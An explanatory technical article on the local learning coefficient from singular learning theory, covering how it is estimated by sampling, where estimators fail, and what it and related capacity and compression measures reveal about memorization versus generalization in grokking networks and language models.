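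Lau and colleagues also found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave image classifiers lower estimated LLCs and higher test accuracy, although training loss reached zero in most runs. This is consistent with training tending toward low-LLC solutions, but changing these settings could affect the LLC and the accuracy separately.

### Why the LLC is not curvature

Curvature, given by the second derivatives of the loss, is an older measure of the room around a solution. In the network with two weights, the largest curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function. The LLC is 1/2 at both.

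Lau and colleagues proved that the local learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables that preserves the loss. Such a change stretches or squeezes small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it alters c in the volume law but not the exponent. The invariance applies only as the tolerance approaches zero, and the volume at a fixed tolerance can still change.

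Curvature also fails at singular solutions because a common measure of it, the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives, is undefined there. A single free direction makes the determinant zero. Second derivatives also cannot distinguish w⁴ from w⁶ at their minimum, since both second derivatives are zero there, but the LLC is 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶.

### The LLC as a description length

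The LLC is closely related to the length of a two-part code (the model plus the data given the model). Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that a two-part code exists whose total length exceeds the ideal by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The ideal is the length of the data for someone who already knows the true distribution.

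In this code, the sender and receiver share the network's architecture and a finite list of candidate distributions, chosen so that everything the network can represent is close to some candidate. A candidate gets a short code if a large share of the weight space produces nearly the same predictions. The best spacing for the list is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. With a coarser list, the data takes more bits to encode, and a finer list uses bits to specify differences too small to detect from n examples. The volume of weight space that matches a candidate to within a tolerance of 1/n is proportional to n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm gives the main term of the candidate's code length, λ log n.

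With 3,831 examples and an LLC of 100, the main term is about 1,190 bits, or 149 bytes, while the table for the same training set takes 3.3 kilobytes. But the theorem doesn't specify the size of the bounded term, which at this scale could easily be larger than the difference between the two. The theorem also assumes independent examples, a network that can represent the true distribution exactly, and probabilities that never come too close to zero. A network that answers modular addition with near certainty comes close to violating the last assumption, because it gives wrong answers probabilities near zero.

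Urdshals and colleagues also derived, less formally, how many bits each weight needs if rounding may raise the loss by at most ε:

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

A grid cell around the trained weights should have no more volume than the near-optimal region. Consider two weights between −1 and 1 with a loss of w₁², so that w₂ has no effect and λ is 1/2. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight, or 6.6 in total. An ideal code takes the same total, because w₁ must lie in an interval 0.02 wide out of a range of 2, which takes log₂ 100 or 6.6 bits, and w₂ takes none.

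Rounding both weights to the same grid is less efficient. A square cell with the same area as the near-optimal region has sides of 0.2, but the band is only 0.02 wide, so uniform rounding needs about 6.6 bits for each weight, twice what the formula gives. The formula describes how far someone could compress a network if they knew which directions were free. Urdshals and colleagues nevertheless found that estimated LLCs track the effects of ordinary rounding in language models.

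### Estimating the exponent by sampling

Nobody can map the near-optimal region of a network with thousands of weights directly. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around the trained solution and measure how much the loss rises. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights, w*, and record their loss.
2. Calculate the gradient on a random batch of training examples and take a small step downhill.
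3. Add a pull back toward w*, proportional to the distance from it.
4. Add random noise to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times, discard the early part of the run, and average the loss over the rest.

Steps 2 to 4 together change the weights by

(s/2) · [−nβ∇L + γ(w* − w)] + noise,

where s is the step size and also the variance of the noise, ∇L is the gradient, and γ is the strength of the pull. The inverse temperature, β, determines how strongly the loss holds the weights in place against the noise. The theory recommends 1/log n. The estimate is then

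λ ≈ nβ · (average loss − loss at w*).

With 3,831 examples, nβ is about 464, so an average rise of 0.1 gives an estimate of 46.

Multiplying by nβ recovers the exponent because, if we ignore the pull, the sampler visits each setting with probability proportional to exp(−nβL). When the loss is w², the average loss under this distribution is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. When the loss is w⁴, the estimate is 1/4. A free direction adds nothing because moving along it doesn't raise the loss.

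The pull keeps the sampler from moving to a different solution, but it can bias the result. With a loss of w², a pull of strength γ lowers the estimate from 1/2 to nβ/(2nβ + γ). At nβ = 464 and γ = 1, the estimate is 0.499. For language models, Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, which would give 0.08 with the w² loss. They got LLCs in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, and they list such unrealistic values among the method's serious problems. The strong pull may partly explain these values.

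Choosing the temperature involves a similar compromise. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger nβ keeps the sampler closer to the solution, which reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier. If nβ is too small, the sampler may leave the region around the solution. In principle the temperature should cancel out of the formula, but Urdshals and colleagues report that it affected their estimates and the recommended value was not stable in their models.

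### Networks with known answers

The best test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices without an activation function. They can compute only what a single matrix could, but their solutions have a complicated geometry, and Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for the smallest LLC among those solutions in 2024. For example, a single 10 × 10 matrix has 100 weights and an LLC of 50. A product of two such matrices has 200 weights, but if the target has rank 2, the smallest LLC is 42.

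Lau and colleagues tested randomly generated deep linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million weights. Their estimates closely followed the theoretical values from Aoyagi's formula across this range, whether sampling began at an exact solution or at weights found by training. But the formula gives the smallest LLC among all exact solutions, and the tested solution could have a higher one. Hitchcock and Hoogland later removed this uncertainty by constructing solutions whose LLC they could calculate exactly.

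Good results on deep linear networks may not carry over to other networks. In these networks, the LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. The loss function w⁴ has one such direction, but its LLC is 1/4 instead of 1/2, so the test doesn't cover this kind of flatness.

Exact values are scarce for ordinary networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds for small nonlinear networks. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, compute the LLC exactly for any polynomial loss, but only for models with two weights.

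Furman and Lau compared the estimator with a slower sampler on a small ReLU network and got nearly identical results. This shows that using small batches added little error, but both samplers could share other errors. They also rescaled the layers of ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same, as the theory requires. To get this result, they had to set a different step size for each layer by hand, based on the known scaling factor.

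### Wrong answers without a warning

The step size has the largest effect on accuracy. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't travel far enough and the estimate is too low, while too large a step causes numerical errors that raise the estimate or make the calculation fail. Lau and colleagues recommend checking that the loss has stopped rising before averaging it, because even a slow rise can cause a serious underestimate.

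The estimate can also be negative, unlike the true LLC, if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the starting point. Weight decay can cause this because training then minimizes the loss plus a penalty, while the sampler may use the loss alone. The theory also defines the LLC at a minimum of the loss over all possible examples, and a network that has only memorized its training examples is usually not at one. Researchers can treat the training set as the whole population, but Larsson notes that there is still no rigorous connection between this version of the LLC and the original.

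Sampler settings that work for one network can fail on another. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an LLC estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a grokked network after calibrating the sampler. With settings carried over from a different network, the estimate was 157 ± 57. The estimate for one block of the grokked network was 147 ± 2, higher than the calibrated estimate for the whole network, which is suspicious because letting more weights vary normally raises the LLC. The estimate for a single inactive unit was negative.

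Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights. The two based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, which adapt the step size to each weight, were accurate over the widest range of settings and were better at ranking solutions by their true LLCs. The original sampler of Lau and colleagues could also be accurate on average, but only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs broke down.

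They then tried the original sampler and the RMSProp version on attention heads in a small language model. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed obviously, returning no valid number, while the original sampler could return plausible but inaccurate values without any obvious warning. No proof guarantees that any of these samplers converge in such networks. Existing proofs typically require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance, but it grows faster than that in a deep linear network with more than one layer.

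Comparing two networks under identical settings avoids only some of these problems, because the errors depend on the kind of solution. In networks with up to about 10,000 weights, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the original sampler was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the coefficient at those with the most freedom. The two adaptive samplers systematically overestimated it at typical solutions. If a rule has much more freedom than a table, either error would exaggerate the difference between their coefficients.

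## The local learning coefficient during memorization and generalization

If the LLC distinguishes lookup solutions from compact algorithms, it should be higher for a network that stores a table than for one that has learned the addition rule, and the gap should widen as the table grows. Experimenters can test this by comparing networks trained on the addition table with networks trained on random tables of similar size, which no compact rule could reproduce.

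### Addition compared with random tables

In an early comparison of this kind, participants in an October 2023 hackathon estimated the LLC of one-layer networks trained on addition modulo p, and of networks with the same architecture trained on 80% of a random table. In the random tables, each pair of numbers had an arbitrary answer that was the same in either order. The networks trained on these tables could only memorize, so they are a proper negative control.

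For addition, the estimated LLC was close to 8p. For the random tables, it grew roughly as p² and, up to p = 25, matched the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, these formulas give 200 for addition and 500, before the offset, for a random table. The linear growth for addition makes sense because even a network that computes the rule has to store what each of the p symbols means.

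The growth rates are more reliable than the exact figures. The addition networks had about twice the LLC the experimenters expected from theory. The match with 0.8p² may also be partly a coincidence, because the order of the two numbers didn't matter and the training set therefore contained only about 0.48p² separate answers. Above p = 25, the random-table networks no longer reached a training loss near zero, and the quadratic fit got worse. The reliable ranges for the two kinds of network therefore barely overlap.

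The LLC hardly depended on how many frequencies a network had learned. At p = 53, the addition networks had learned between four and seven frequencies, but their LLCs were within about 10% of one another, even though the number of directions, at two per frequency, would rise from 8 to 14. One possible explanation is that each frequency is a working version of the rule, so the network stays near-optimal as long as one of them remains intact. The near-optimal region would then be a union of several regions, and its exponent would be the lowest of theirs, however many there were. This explanation is incomplete, because a network with several frequencies has a much lower loss than it would with one.

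### Tracking the test loss

The same researchers estimated the LLC at many points during training. The estimates closely followed the test loss, although they used only training examples. A later run with a standard software package gave the same result. The estimates were consistent between runs with the same settings, even though a network in the middle of training isn't at a minimum of the loss.

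In a follow-up with almost the same settings, the weight norm tracked the test loss about as well as the LLC did, so the LLC curve may contain little information that the norm lacks on this task. In a transformer trained on regression problems, however, the LLC fell during some later stages of training while the norm rose.

### Formulas for a quadratic network

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives LLCs for a network simple enough to allow it, with K hidden units. To compute a + b, each hidden unit adds one weight for a to one weight for b and squares the sum. Each of the p outputs is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Each hidden unit therefore has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing weights.

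If the loss rises quadratically in every direction that changes the outputs, the LLC is half the number of such directions, so the derivations count them. Early in training, the outgoing weights fit the training answers quickly while the incoming weights barely move. The formula for memorization therefore treats the incoming weights as frozen and counts only directions among the outgoing weights. Later, the hidden units learn features suited to the task, and the formula for this stage includes all the weights. Each unit has 3p weights but contributes only 3p − 1 directions, because multiplying its incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c² leaves the outputs unchanged.

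The paper's main experiment uses p = 53 and K = 1,024, which gives these values:

| Solution | Weights that can vary | Formula | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower bound | Outgoing | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,783 |
| Memorizing, upper bound | Outgoing | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Rule, using all hidden units | All | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |
| Rule, using k distinct units | All | k(3p − 1)/2 | 79k |

The paper describes grokking as a move from a higher LLC to a lower one, but the formulas give the rule a higher LLC than memorizing if the rule uses all 1,024 units. The outputs of 1,024 random hidden units are linearly independent over the roughly 1,124 training questions, so the upper bound is the right figure for memorizing. The rule's LLC is lower than that bound only if the rule uses at most 343 distinct units, about a third of the total.

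The paper doesn't compare the two values numerically. It calls the late formula a generic reference value and says that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct units, which would lower its LLC, but it doesn't report how many the trained networks used in effect. The number could plausibly be below 343, since Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, which also squares its hidden signals, learned addition modulo 97 with 128 units. At p = 53, 128 units would give an LLC of 10,112.

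The late formula is also too high for this task even if every unit matters. It counts 161,792 independent ways to change the outputs, but the whole addition table has only 53 × 2,809 = 148,877 output values. The derivation assumes that every change in the function alters the output for some input the network receives. This network only ever receives one a and one b at a time, so some changes don't affect any of its outputs.

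The two formulas also let different weights vary, but this mismatch matters much less than the unknown number of effective units. Letting the incoming weights vary can only raise a memorizing network's LLC. But by the same kind of count, its LLC on the training loss can't exceed about 29,800, because the training questions have about 59,600 output values. At that limit, the rule would have the lower LLC with up to 377 distinct units instead of 343.

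### A peak before generalization

The measured curves move in the predicted direction. The paper averages 100 training runs that differ only in their random seed, each with 40% of the table as training data. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once. The LLC kept rising to a peak and then declined, while test accuracy climbed sharply. Runs with other moduli, widths, learning rates and weight decays gave similar curves.

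These curves can't show whether the formulas are right. Changing the sampler's settings changed the estimated LLC of a single trained network by orders of magnitude, so the paper keeps the settings fixed and interprets only relative changes. It also has no negative control, so part of the decline could come from continued training with weight decay. The hackathon's random tables are a better control, but they covered only networks that had finished training.

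The paper also reports the Hessian trace during training, a common measure of curvature that sums the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. The trace and the LLC rose and fell together until the networks had generalized. After that, the LLC kept falling until it levelled off, while the trace began to rise.

The LLC can fall while the trace rises because the LLC, unlike the trace, doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. Suppose that the loss near a solution changes from w₁² + w₂² to 10,000w₁², so that w₂ no longer matters. The LLC falls from 1 to 1/2, but the trace rises from 4 to 20,000. The paper suggests that late training likewise simplifies the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that still affect it. The two measures behave similarly during the transition itself, but their divergence late in training is evidence that the LLC estimator doesn't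 just measure average curvature.

Higher learning rates went with lower LLC peaks and less severe grokking. The paper measures severity as the average gap between training and test accuracy over a run, counting it as zero if the network doesn't end with at least 95% test accuracy. Its suggested interpretation is that high learning rates keep training away from solutions with a high LLC. A higher learning rate can also make the whole process faster, which would shrink the average gap by itself.

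### Why wider networks end with a higher LLC

In the same experiments, the final LLC grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width eventually generalized. If a wide network used the same few units as a narrow one and left the rest idle, the two should have about the same LLC, because idle units leave many weights free to vary. The paper concludes that the wide network's solution uses the extra directions and is not just a small network with redundant units added.

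That seems reasonable for these networks, since little in their training would push them to use fewer units. Weight decay does favour using fewer units, because in this architecture dividing one unit's contribution equally among eight doubles the smallest squared norm that can produce it. But the weight decay in the main experiment was only 0.00001. Stronger weight decay might make the final LLC depend less on width. Part of the growth could also come from the estimator, which may add a small amount for each weak direction, and these amounts would add up in a wide network.

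By contrast, the largest hackathon network had more than three times as many weights as the smallest, but its LLC was only slightly higher. The LLC therefore does not always grow in proportion to width in networks that learn addition.

Where the LLC does increase with width, no fixed cut-off can separate tables from rules. A wide network that computes the rule could have a higher LLC than a narrow one that has memorized its training set. To rank two networks by LLC, one would need to give them the same width and sampler settings.

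### Moving from a general method to memorized tasks

Some networks change in the opposite direction, from a general method to one that relies on memory. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this change in transformers in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each input sequence contains 16 examples of an unknown linear relationship, in which y is a weighted sum of eight numbers plus noise. Each sequence uses one set of eight weights, called a task, and the training data contains M different tasks. The transformer has to predict each y from the examples before it.

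Two methods work well. Ridge regression estimates the eight weights from the examples in the sequence. It works for tasks the transformer has never seen, and its size doesn't depend on M, the number of training tasks. The other method stores all the training tasks and averages them, giving more influence to those that fit the sequence so far. It is the most accurate method on the training tasks but is worse than ridge regression on new ones, and it has to store eight more numbers for each additional task.

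With up to 128 training tasks, the fully trained transformers behaved as if they had stored the tasks. With 362 or more they behaved like ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 they were in between. For the transformers trained on 16 to 128 tasks, loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose as they specialized in the training tasks. Their predictions on one of the training tasks also moved toward those of ridge regression and then away from them.

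Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with the tradeoff between loss and LLC in the free energy formula. Ridge regression has a higher loss on the training tasks but a lower LLC if M is large enough, in which case a Bayesian learner would prefer ridge regression until it had seen enough data. They propose that something similar happens over training time, but acknowledge that nobody knows the exact principle.

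To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLCs of fully trained transformers with different values of M. In their main experiment they did not track the LLC through a single training run, so they inferred the rise in complexity during the detour from separate networks. The LLC of the transformers that stored tasks grew with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the value of M where the detour first appeared. It stopped growing above M = 32, even though the list of tasks keeps getting longer. They suggest that those transformers may only partly implement the method that uses stored tasks.

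With very few tasks, the stored list had a lower LLC than ridge regression. A method that relies on memory can therefore have a low LLC, just as a short enough table can need smaller weights than the addition rule.

Two observations don't fit the explanation well. In theory, memorizing the tasks should always replace ridge regression eventually, because it has the lower loss for any finite M, but transformers trained on 362 or more tasks kept using ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity and insufficient training as possible reasons. They also note that this tradeoff doesn't account for grokking, in which complexity falls while the training loss stays about the same. The Bayesian theory can describe such a change only by including smaller terms that the formula leaves out.

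### Estimating the volumes directly

Some researchers have used the Wang–Landau method from statistical physics to estimate the near-optimal volume itself instead of its exponent. The method takes a random walk through weight space and steers away from combinations of training performance and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed to visit all combinations equally often shows how much volume each one occupies.

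*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment on modular arithmetic. Solutions that generalized occupied far more volume than those that only memorized, and there was no narrow passage between them. This supports the idea that the generalizing solution is simpler, but makes the long delay before grokking harder to explain.

Chan and colleagues attribute the delay between memorization and generalization to slow movement of the weights. In their transformers, which learned x² + y modulo 67, the distance the weights moved in 20 passes through the data fell from about 1 to 0.01 during memorization, and eventually to 0.0001. Whenever training followed too straight a path, they randomly swapped 1% of the weights within a layer, and the networks generalized much sooner. A swap leaves the weight norm unchanged, so its immediate effect can't come from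 a smaller norm.

A solution that is typical of a large volume can still look complex by another measure. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, compared a network found by Wang–Landau sampling with one trained by AdamW. Both had the same weight norm and answered every test question on addition modulo 67 correctly, but their effective ranks were very different:

| Matrix | Trained by AdamW | Found by sampling |
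|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 63.8 | 68.7 |
| Query | 2.2 | 96.8 |
| MLP block, input | 48.1 | 116.1 |
| MLP block, output | 33.7 | 116.6 |

These figures come from one network of each kind. Zhang and colleagues interpret the higher ranks as richer features. They also found that the sampled network kept about 95% test accuracy after learning 500 random examples, while the other fell to about 75%. But the high ranks could equally be noise. If many weights are free to vary, a typical solution has random values for those weights, which raises its effective rank without making its rule more complicated.

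The amount of training data also affects which solutions occupy the most volume. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied image classifiers whose weights could only be 1 or −1, with 30, 300 or 600 training images. They estimated the most common test accuracy among networks that fitted every training image. Networks trained by gradient descent were more accurate than that, but their advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. So with little data, most of the volume can belong to solutions that generalize less well than the ones training finds.

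Measurements around a single trained network conflict on grokking. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, moved away from the trained weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the training loss passed a threshold. On arithmetic modulo 97, the volume calculated from these distances shrank steadily throughout grokking. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, training loss barely changed, while test accuracy rose greatly and the volume fell sharply.

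This is consistent with a falling LLC, because Fan and colleagues measured the volume at a fixed loss tolerance of 0.01. In the earlier example, if w₂ is limited to values between −1 and 1, changing the loss from w₁² + w₂² to 10,000w₁² shrinks the near-optimal area from 0.031 to 0.004 at that tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.000001, the same change makes the area about 13 times larger. Random directions also rarely line up with the free ones, so Fan and colleagues' method probably responds more to average curvature than to the number of free directions.

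Their method did detect memorization in image classifiers. Adding wrongly labelled images to the training set usually gave the trained networks much smaller volumes, even with only about 3% extra images. Smaller volumes thus accompanied memorization in the image classifiers but generalization in modular arithmetic.

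## Complexity in language models

A network trained on modular addition has one rule to learn, whereas a language model learns grammar, facts and many skills from the same text and also memorizes some passages word for word. A single complexity number for a language model therefore covers the rules and the stored material together.

### Rounding the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues, who proved the theorem linking the LLC to code length, also tested whether language models with a higher LLC are harder to compress. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, an open model family whose developers saved the weights at many points during training.

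In their main test, Urdshals and colleagues move any weight outside the range from −m to m to the nearest end of that range, then round all the weights to an evenly spaced grid between −m and m. For each grid size n_q, they choose the m that increases the loss least. The critical n_q is the smallest grid size that keeps the increase in loss within 0.5, so a model with a higher critical n_q is less compressible. An increase of 0.5 is substantial, since it raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 65%. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend there, and other tolerances gave similar results.

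In each model, the critical n_q rose with the LLC, and a straight line fitted the points with an R² of at least 0.98. But the fits exclude checkpoints before step 2,000 and after step 90,000, where the original training runs seemed unstable. The 14-million and 70-million models also lack the step-90,000 checkpoint, because the rounding procedure failed on it. The lines leave out some of the remaining checkpoints too, so the R² describes the stretches of training where the relationship is straight.

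The high R² is also weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the LLC and the critical n_q both rise during training, and any two quantities that grow steadily over the same period will correlate strongly. The LLC rose smoothly in all but the smallest models, and plotting the critical n_q against the training step gave curves much like those against the LLC. A better test would compare models that had trained for equally long but differed in LLC for some other reason.

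The relationship holds only in relative terms. For a model with a billion weights and an LLC of 500, the theoretical formula gives 0.0000005 bits per weight at this tolerance, while even restricting each weight to three values takes 1.6 bits per weight. The formula is meant for tiny tolerances, and the estimated LLCs are probably far too low.

The strong pull in their sampler also makes the estimate depend on curvature. If the loss is roughly quadratic, a direction with a second derivative of 1 adds about 0.045 to the estimate, and one with a second derivative of 0.01 adds about 0.0005. Each would add 1/2 to the true LLC. The Pythia estimates may therefore be closer to a measure of total curvature than to the exponent in the theory. Each sampling run also had only 100 or 200 steps, yet a single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end chip.

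Other kinds of compression gave less consistent results. When some weight matrices were reduced to low rank, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less reduction, but the trend flattened late in the largest model's training. Removing attention heads at random gave curves too uneven to compare with the LLC.

These results don't show whether a model is memorizing. In a grokking run, complexity falls while the training loss stays about the same, which suggests that a rule is replacing a lookup table. Pythia's complexity rises while its training loss falls, as one would expect of a model that is learning more grammar, facts and verbatim passages. Researchers have to split the total complexity into parts to find out how much of the increase is memorization.

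### Subtracting what a reference model knows

Morris and colleagues split it by asking how many bits a trained model saves for someone who already has a good general model of the data. They call these bits unintended memorization. If the reference model gives a passage probability p and the trained model gives it probability q, the number of memorized bits is

log₂ max(p, q) − log₂ p.

For example, if the reference gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁶⁰, the trained model has memorized 40 bits of it. If the trained model gives it a lower probability than the reference does, the number of memorized bits is zero. Whatever the reference can predict counts as generalization.

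This avoids a problem with the usual test, which checks whether a model can complete a passage from its training data. A model may complete "2 + 2 =" correctly without having memorized that line. When Morris and colleagues trained models on very large, deduplicated sets of web text, the models completed training passages at almost the same rate as unseen ones, so generalization explains the successful completions.

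To measure capacity, they removed generalization by training on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They trained GPT-style models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights for a million steps on datasets of increasing size. The number of memorized bits grew with the dataset and then levelled off, and that plateau is the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences.

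Capacity per weight depends on the network and on what it has to store:

| Network | Stored material | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformers (Song and Ye) | Random labels | 0.785 |
| GPT-style models, 16-bit weights (Morris and colleagues) | Random tokens | 3.51 |
| GPT-style models, 32-bit weights (Morris and colleagues) | Random tokens | 3.83 |

Doubling the precision of the weights increased the amount they stored by only 9%, so most of the extra digits store nothing useful. The figures are lower limits, because better training might fit more into the same weights.

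*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures capacity in already trained language models by adding a small set of new weights and training only those. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the added weights stored at least 2.00 bits each. With some smaller models, the measured capacity was zero on the largest dataset, although training had clearly changed the model. On one of them, the number of bits needed to encode an unseen random sequence fell from 1,068 to about 840. But every training sequence still needed at least the 704 bits that plain guessing takes, so none counted toward the measured capacity. A low reading can therefore mean that training was too short.

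Researchers also use capacity to study models whose weights are secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the number of facts such a model stores to estimate how many weights it has. It cites an earlier estimate that models can store about 2 bits per weight for synthetic facts.

A model's capacity limits how much of its training data it can have memorized. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of the text. It must have discarded or generalized nearly everything, but we can't tell from its capacity how it divides those 3.6 gigabytes between rules and stored passages.

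The subtraction separates what is specific to one dataset from what is common to many, which isn't quite the distinction between lookup solutions and compact algorithms either. For web text, the reference was a model trained on a much larger collection that included the smaller model's training data. If both models have stored the capital of France as an isolated fact, like an entry in a lookup table, the method still counts it as generalization.

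### Capacity and the onset of grokking

Morris and colleagues concluded that models memorize until they reach capacity and only then begin to generalize. On both random tokens and text, test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model has to share information between examples once it can no longer store them separately. They call this change "grokking", but it appears as the dataset grows, not as training continues.

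Song and Ye tested whether capacity also predicts grokking in the usual sense. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the modular division table. At p = 113, the training answers contain about 43,300 bits, so at 0.785 bits per weight a network needs about 55,000 weights to store them. Many larger networks still generalized without a delay, so capacity alone does not determine the size at which grokking begins.

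Comparing learning speeds worked much better. For each network size, Song and Ye measured how long the network took to learn division and how long it took to memorize random labels with the same number of bits. As the networks got larger, memorization sped up more than generalization did and eventually overtook it. The size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which all ten random seeds began to show a delay (rank correlation 0.988 over ten values of p). But the equal-time size was typically about 48% too high, and the error changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating for each setup.

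Capacity still matters because it affects the speed of memorization. The time to memorize depended almost entirely on f, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

epochs to memorize ≈ 12 · exp(11.1f).

A network takes about 37 epochs (passes through the training data) to memorize a dataset that fills 10% of its capacity, and about 3,100 to memorize one that fills 50%. A larger network memorizes the same data in fewer epochs because the data fills less of its capacity.

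Song and Ye fitted similar formulas to both learning times for p between 97 and 139, then extrapolated. The formulas predict that no network size will grok consistently above p ≈ 168, because memorizing is never faster than generalizing there. This boundary was too low, since some network sizes still grokked consistently at p = 173, 181 and 191, though none of the sizes tested did at 193, 197 or 199. The extrapolation was reasonably successful given its 95% interval of 149 to 193, but it concerns only modular arithmetic. Song and Ye leave open how to measure the time to generalize on natural text.

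### A language with a known grammar

The choice of reference model matters less if the experimenter knows exactly how much a rule can explain. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) makes this possible with an artificial language. The language has 60 words, divided into six categories of ten. Every string has one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, with a word from category U at the beginning or end.

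A model that has learned nothing assigns equal probability to each of the 60 words at all six positions, so a string takes 6 × log₂ 60, or 35.44 bits. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but stored no information about its particular training strings needs one bit for the position of the U word and log₂ 10 bits for each of the six words, or 20.93 bits in total. Learning the grammar can therefore save 14.51 bits per string, and Wang and colleagues attribute any further saving on training strings to stored information about those particular strings.

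In this language, memorizing the training set perfectly saves only one bit per string more than learning the grammar perfectly. The training set contains one million of the two million grammatical strings. A model that had memorized exactly which strings belong to it would need log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.93 bits, for each one, while a model that had learned only the grammar would need 20.93. Memorization is much easier to detect in the grammatical strings left out of training, because a model that gives them almost no probability needs many bits to encode them.

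Wang and colleagues trained three small transformers for a million steps. At first, the code lengths of training strings and unseen strings fell together toward 20.93 bits in all three models. In the smallest model, they stayed close to that level. In the other two, the code length of training strings later dropped below it while that of unseen strings rose, most of all in the largest model. By the end, the largest model gave almost every training string a higher probability than a typical unseen one.

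They present this as evidence against the order that Morris and colleagues proposed, since generalization came long before memorization. But the two sets of results may be compatible. Morris and colleagues mainly compared models at the end of long training on datasets of different sizes. The largest model here would also look like a memorizer if measured only at the end, because the early stage of generalization is visible only during training. The order may also depend on the setup, because these models were trained without weight decay on a large share of a very regular language.

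The comparison with unseen strings is probably more useful than the 20.93-bit threshold. A model could memorize some examples while its grammar was still imperfect, and its average loss would then stay above the threshold. For natural language, the threshold is unknown, so researchers have to use a reference model instead.

### Separating weights by curvature

The methods so far measure how many bits a model has memorized, but not where in the weights those bits are stored. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the weights used to recite memorized passages from those used across many inputs.

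The loss on a single memorized passage is usually very sensitive to certain changes in the weights, but these changes differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction in weight space has a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for 999 others, so its average curvature is 0.1. Another direction has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 passages, so its average is 1. Directions used for memorization therefore have lower curvature than shared directions when averaged over many texts.

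Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it one weight matrix at a time. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Run ordinary text through the model, and record the signals entering the matrix and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the main directions of variation in each of the two records.
3. Pair every input direction with every output direction. Each pair defines one component of the matrix, and multiplying the strengths of its two directions gives its approximate curvature.
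4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The researchers applied this method to three layers of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, and kept 60% of the curvature. The edit reduced the share of memorized training passages that the model reproduced exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The method itself doesn't require a list of memorized passages, but the researchers used one to choose which layers to edit.

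The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text at hand | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% for naming the person who runs a company but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

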